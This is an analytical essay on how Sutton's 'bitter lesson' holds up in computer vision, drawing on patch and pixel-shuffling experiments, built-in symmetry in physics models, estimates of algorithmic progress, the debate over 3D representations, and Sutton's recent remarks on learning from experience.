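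Nguyen and colleagues also tried to destroy locality another way. They kept 16×16 patches but first swapped pixels around the image, using the same swaps for every image. After 25,000 swaps, which moved almost every pixel, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Removing the position codes instead lowered it only to 81.2%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the swaps did so much damage because they undermined weight sharing as well as locality. The network applies one formula to every patch, but after the swaps each patch's pixels come from a different jumble of positions. The researchers conclude that removing both assumptions at once is "not yet feasible". Neyshabur's network lacked both, but it was used only on tiny images, and its accuracy was well below the best of its day.

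In *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues treated each pixel of full-size ImageNet images as a separate item. A 224×224 image then has 50,176 items, compared with 196 when it is divided into 16×16 patches. Attention compares every item with every other, so it would have to handle 65,536 times as many pairs. For these runs, they used a different design whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of items. Accuracy rose from 82.6% with 16×16 patches to 83.9% with 8×8 patches and 84.6% with single pixels.

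Wang and colleagues call patches a compromise forced by limited memory and computation, which is close to what Sutton would have predicted. But smaller patches also mean more computation per image, so dropping an assumption isn't the only source of the gain. Most of the gain came from the first halving, and going from 2×2 patches to single pixels added just 0.1 points. The standard 16×16 patch is also still in use. *Growing to See* (2026) includes it in the training recipe for DINOv3, a recent vision transformer from Meta.

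### Was Brooks right about the cost?

Brooks's prediction looks wrong if it is judged by the vision transformer, which needed less computation than the ResNets of 2020. But a vision transformer doesn't learn everything about shifts from data. If an image moves by exactly 16 pixels, its patches move over by one place and the same formulas apply to them, except that their position codes are different.

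A fully connected network is a stricter test. In Neyshabur's deeper design, the version with small windows and no shared weights has 3.42 million weights and does as many multiplications as the convolutional version. The fully connected version has 256 million weights, so running it takes about 75 times as many multiplications. Its weight count grows with the fourth power of the image's width, while the small-window version's grows with the square. For images 224 pixels wide instead of 32, the ratio would be 49 times larger, or roughly 3,700. The fully connected version was also far less accurate, at 63.6% against 89.8%.

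So "many orders of magnitude" is about right for a network with no spatial structure. But nearly all of the extra computation comes from connecting distant pixels, and Brooks was talking about objects that can appear anywhere, which shared weights are meant to handle. Dropping shared weights alone added no multiplications and lowered accuracy by one to four points. That drop probably understates the difficulty, because Neyshabur trained every network on altered copies of the images, which can teach a network to tolerate shifts.

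### Labels and altered images

Training on altered copies of images is a second way to build in knowledge. AlexNet's designers added shifted and mirrored photographs to its training data because a mirrored cat is still a cat. The DINOv3 recipe in *Growing to See* relies on this idea much more heavily. It takes two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph and trains the network to produce similar outputs for all of them. The designers assume that a subject stays the same when it moves or changes size. The recipe also uses position codes with separate horizontal and vertical coordinates, so it has more two-dimensional structure built in than the 2020 transformer did.

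DINOv3 doesn't need labels, however, which weakens Brooks's argument that human work had simply moved into labelling. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' label-free version still scored only 79.9% on ImageNet, about four points below the labelled one. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compares ConvNeXt networks that learned from DINOv3 with ones that learned from ImageNet's labels, and its results are mixed. After full retraining on the inspection task, the DINOv3 versions were best on all the ordinary colour images, while the ImageNet versions were best on X-rays.

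Brooks is right that labels contain human knowledge. But a label gives only the answer for one picture, and the network must still learn how to reach that answer, whereas a colour-constancy stage would prescribe part of the method. Sutton objects to prescribing methods, and he counts huge training sets among the reasons for success in speech recognition.

### When does a correct assumption stop helping?

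In 2025, the physicist Kyle Cranmer asked more generally when a correct assumption stops helping. Experiments on ordinary photographs give a rough answer for convolution. It helped a great deal with a million training images, but with hundreds of millions, a network could do about as well without it.

Many people have far fewer images than that, and researchers are still adding spatial assumptions back into transformers to help them. *IBiT* (2025) uses learned masks to give attention some of the properties of convolution, so that transformers can learn from much smaller datasets. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) reports only marginal gains from its added assumptions when mid-sized models train on all of ImageNet, but substantial gains when data for the final task are scarce, even for models with hundreds of millions of parameters. Not every correct hint helps, however. In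 *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, Zhouluo (2026) gave networks hand-crafted edge maps, gradients and wavelets alongside small CIFAR images. The effects of these inputs varied by network, while more training images helped consistently.

In physics, correct assumptions seem to stay useful for much longer. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how rigid objects move and collide, with and without the symmetries of space built in. The networks with built-in symmetry performed better at every computing budget tested. When data were limited, the other networks could catch up by training on altered copies of the data, but only with enough passes through the data. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) finds that built-in symmetry matters more as models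 grow, for networks that predict the forces between atoms.

Cranmer had made a similar point about lattice field theory, which models particles on a grid of points in space and time. Nielsen quotes him as saying that some problems in the field are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once the symmetries are enforced. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to encode.

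Another likely reason for the difference is how exact the symmetry is. Rotating an isolated molecule doesn't change its energy at all, so a network gains nothing from being free to learn otherwise. The shift symmetry of photographs is only approximate, because objects get cut off at the border, skies tend to be at the top, and photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. With enough photographs, a network can learn these exceptions as well as the symmetry.

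## How the example is used in arguments about scaling

People also cite the vision example in arguments about scaling, which means improving an AI system by giving it more computation, data and parameters. Their conclusions depend on how they read the essay. Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes two readings in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. The "soft" reading is that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation. Rogers, who works on language processing, doubts that many researchers in that field seriously hold the hard version.

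The vision example can support only the soft reading. AlexNet needed a lot of computation, but it also needed labelled photographs and new training methods, and later winners introduced new designs. Sutton also rejects the hard reading. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "You need fancy algorithms", but that they must scale with computation.

Even the soft reading needs care, because the winning networks contained human knowledge in the form of convolution. Short versions of the story tend to obscure this. For example, *The Better Lesson?* counts convolutional networks among "general-purpose" designs when it introduces Sutton's argument. The record supports a claim about degree, namely that the method with less built-in knowledge won.

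### How long is "ultimately"?

Sutton writes that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective". Nielsen, who describes himself as an interested outsider to the field, objects that "ultimately" could mean 5, 20 or 100 years. Even if Sutton is right, a researcher still doesn't know whether to rely on knowledge, computation or a mixture of the two for the next five or ten years.

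Nielsen's main example is chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, examined roughly 200 million positions per second, but evaluated them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. AlphaZero later learned the game from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware, but admits he has no evidence for this.

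Vision provides some similar evidence. Convolutional networks took 23 years to get from reading zip codes to winning the ImageNet challenge, and systems built on SIFT were still winning it in 2011. Someone who chose SIFT for a five-year recognition project in 2000 probably chose well, but the same choice in 2011 looked like a mistake about a year later. Applying the essay's argument would have led to the same decision in both years. In 3D reconstruction, SIFT is still the standard choice 27 years after it was introduced.

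The one shorter period Sutton gives, slightly longer than a typical research project, is how long he expects a large increase in computation to take. But vision researchers also had to wait for labelled photographs and better training methods.

Nielsen advises keeping the bitter lesson in mind as a heuristic and testing it case by case. He suspects that hybrids often beat either pure approach, and gives image networks as an example because the best ones use ideas specific to images. The vision transformer is a partial exception because it doesn't use convolution, but it still uses patches and position embeddings.

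### How much of the progress came from computation?

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, estimates how much computation contributed to progress on ImageNet. They fitted a statistical model to the results of published networks and divided the credit between computation, data and algorithms using Shapley values. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, so the result doesn't depend on which factor is counted first.

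Erdil and Besiroglu found that algorithms were roughly as important as computation. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction per year. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, equivalent to an 8-fold to 1.4-fold reduction per year.

This is strong evidence against the hard reading, at least for the period it covers. It is much less informative about the soft reading, because "algorithms" here includes any change that makes training more efficient. The estimate doesn't separate the changes that help every kind of network, which Sutton would welcome, from those that rely on knowledge of images.

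Algorithms seem to account for a larger share of progress in today's general models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records.

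It would be a mistake to conclude that computation has stopped mattering. Kaplan also calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45.

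If this is right, doubling the computation for experiments while keeping the same researchers speeds up progress by about 37%. Companies are buying more computation. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A deeper problem with dividing the credit is that some algorithms work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that do little or even harm performance in small training runs but help more as the runs grow. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains in language models, when extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025, to two such innovations.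 One was the switch to transformers from the older LSTM design. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

The vision transformer shows a similar pattern with data, since it performed worse than ResNets on smaller training sets and better on larger ones. Anyone estimating progress from small data sets would have judged it a regression. Methods like this fit Sutton's advice well, since people had to invent them and they become more useful as computation grows.

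"Algorithmic progress" can also include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data made training 12.0 times more efficient, while switching recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and think that careful data filtering may matter less for larger models. They also argue that research on model design contributed mainly by making large training runs possible, which measuring efficiency at small scale would not show.

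### Are 3D models the next edge detectors?

Vision researchers use the example to argue about the future of their field. In *The flavor of the bitter lesson for computer vision* (2026), Vincent Sitzmann, a computer scientist at MIT, predicts that 3D reconstructions and camera poses (the position and direction of the camera for each picture) will be discarded, as edge detection was. He regards them as hand-crafted intermediate steps. He expects a single network that goes from perception to action to absorb much of what is now computer vision.

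*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from Brown University's vision group, agrees that the bitter lesson has held in vision for some time but disputes that 3D is hand-crafted. Objects have shapes and positions that instruments can measure. People choose only how to store the measurements, for example as a cloud of points or a mesh of triangles. Doctors already treat a CT scan as raw data, even though software reconstructs it from X-ray projections. Ordinary digital photographs also involve some reconstruction, because software fills in colours that the sensor didn't record at each point.

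This is a good answer to the charge that 3D is an arbitrary human invention. But it doesn't distinguish 3D from edges, which are also real and measurable. Researchers stopped writing edge detectors for recognition because trained networks produced more useful measurements, some of which were still edges. They could stop building explicit 3D models into robots for the same reason, even though the shapes are real.

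The Brown group's point about other uses of vision is stronger. An engineer who measures a machine part from photographs wants its dimensions, and a virtual-reality artist wants a scene that looks right to both eyes. In these cases the 3D model is the result, or close to it, unlike edges, which were rarely anyone's final goal. A network that skips the model therefore doesn't produce what these users need. So even if Sitzmann is right about robots, he could be wrong about much of the rest of the field.

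The Brown group also argues that networks may need fewer examples if they learn from 3D data:

| System | Training data |
| --- | --- |
| Image generators | billions of images |
| DreamDojo, which predicts what a robot will see | 44,000 hours of video |
| DUSt3R and VGGT, which reconstruct scenes | 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points |
| TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects | fewer than 1 million 3D objects |
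| A general model for CT scans | 150,000 scans |

These systems do different jobs, and one 3D object can contain as much information as many photographs of it, so the counts are hard to compare. DUSt3R and VGGT also benefited from earlier training on ordinary images. Brown University acknowledges that the effect still needs proper measurement. If the effect is real, it resembles what happened with convolution, where a correct assumption about space helped most when data were scarce. The direct test for robots would be to train the same robot with and without 3D data, at several amounts of data, and see whether the advantage of 3D shrinks as the amount of data grows.

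### Did vision researchers follow the lesson?

*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) tries to measure how closely computer vision has followed Sutton. Yousefi and Collins randomly sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading conference in the field, for 2005 to 2024. They asked three language models to read each title and abstract and score the paper from 0 to 10 on five questions: whether it favours learning over human engineering, favours search over rules of thumb, scales with computation, is general, and follows basic principles of computation and mathematics rather than imitating human thinking.

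Average scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search did not rise similarly. Most of the increase therefore began after AlexNet's win in 2012 but before Sutton published his essay in 2019, which suggests that researchers were responding to results in their own field.

Yousefi and Collins also checked whether papers with higher total scores received more citations. The table shows selected years, and its last column gives the difference in citations associated with one extra point on the 50-point total, calculated from their regression coefficients.

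| Year of paper | Variation in citations (log scale) explained by score | Citations per extra point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 0.7% | +3% |
| 2010 | 0.0% | +1% |
| 2012 | 2.4% | +6% |
| 2015 | 17.0% | +15% |
| 2017 | 13.3% | +20% |
| 2021 | 0.2% | −2% |
| 2024 | 9.2% | +14% |

The results for 2005, 2010 and 2021 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The link was strongest from 2015 to 2017, when deep learning was spreading through the field, and has been weaker and less steady since. Yousefi and Collins describe the lesson as increasingly important for a paper's influence, but their results for the later years don't show a steady increase.

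The scores also probably reward the use of deep learning itself, because the instructions to the language models list it as an example of both learning and generality, and list hand-crafted features as an example of human engineering. A paper could probably score well even if its deep network were full of assumptions about a particular task. So the study may mostly show that deep learning took over computer vision and that early papers on it attracted many citations, which people already knew.

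Yousefi and Collins had no human ratings to compare with the scores. The three language models agreed moderately well on four of the questions, with agreement between 0.57 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect. On the question about basic principles, agreement was only 0.18, but the scores on that question still count towards the total. Since citations measure influence, the study can't show that high-scoring papers had better methods.

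### Sutton's recent use of the example

Sutton retold the example in a lecture at MIT on May 13, 2026. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said vision models that learned their own ways of processing images did better than models in which people had programmed skills such as edge detection. This version is easier to defend than the 2019 one because it identifies learning as the difference, which the original paragraph doesn't state, and it doesn't claim that modern networks use "only" convolution and invariances.

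But Sutton was using the example to support a more ambitious goal, which is to design an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns everything from experience. Neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers meet that standard, because both have built-in assumptions about space, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that removing locality and weight sharing together isn't yet feasible. The history of vision supports building in fewer assumptions, which is well short of Sutton's goal of building in none.

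The example also provides little evidence about learning during use, which Sutton now considers essential. AlexNet learned from a fixed collection of photographs and then stopped learning. Sutton's proposed design, OaK ("options and knowledge"), would keep learning and set problems for itself, as a baby does with toys. He told the MIT audience that he can't yet show large-scale examples of it, partly because networks that keep learning tend to forget what they learned before. He also expects future textbooks to allow for some built-in knowledge but put more emphasis on an agent's ability to develop its own.

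Sutton's view of large language models is mixed. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which he would count as another case of the bitter lesson. In the later interview with Sequoia Capital, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He says learning from the internet let them use far more computation, but the internet is finite and will eventually limit them.

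Patel asked why one couldn't start with a language model and then add learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is fine in principle, but in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", because people get locked into their approach. Convolution seems to be a counterexample from his own essay, since convolutional networks kept up with transformers even at very large scale.

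### Do labels count as human knowledge?

If human-written text makes language models a doubtful case of Sutton's lesson, human labels might make image networks doubtful too. Rogers points out that the essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, which leaves what she calls a "giant loophole" for knowledge that enters through training data made by people. Brooks had made a similar point about labels in 2019.

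This loophole covers AlexNet, which learned from correct answers that people had provided, a method called supervised learning. Sutton told Patel that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". By that standard, the networks in his vision example learned in the wrong way, even though they beat the hand-crafted methods. AlexNet had less knowledge built into its formulas than SIFT, but it depended on far more human labelling than earlier image collections had needed.

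Still, the doubt is weaker for images than for text. People wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from, at least until models began training on machine-written text. A photograph mostly records light, although a person chose where to point the camera. A colour image of 224×224 pixels is about 1.2 million bits before compression, compared with about 10 for its ImageNet label. The label matters more than its size suggests because it determines what the network learns to recognise, but the network still has to learn how to recognise it.

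Sutton asked whether systems that don't depend on people for their data will overtake language models. This has partly happened in vision, where DINOv3, a model trained without labels, does better on some tasks than networks trained with them. However, DINOv3 doesn't learn from experience in Sutton's sense, because it can't act and see what happens.

Rogers thinks a system must depend on people when human knowledge is a large part of what it has to model. For vision, this suggests that the need for human input varies by task. Whether a dog counts as a husky or a malamute is partly a matter of human convention, so a network needs labels, captions or some other human source to learn the names. But a network could in principle learn to judge how far away the dog is using video from a moving camera, since distance does not depend on what people call the dog.
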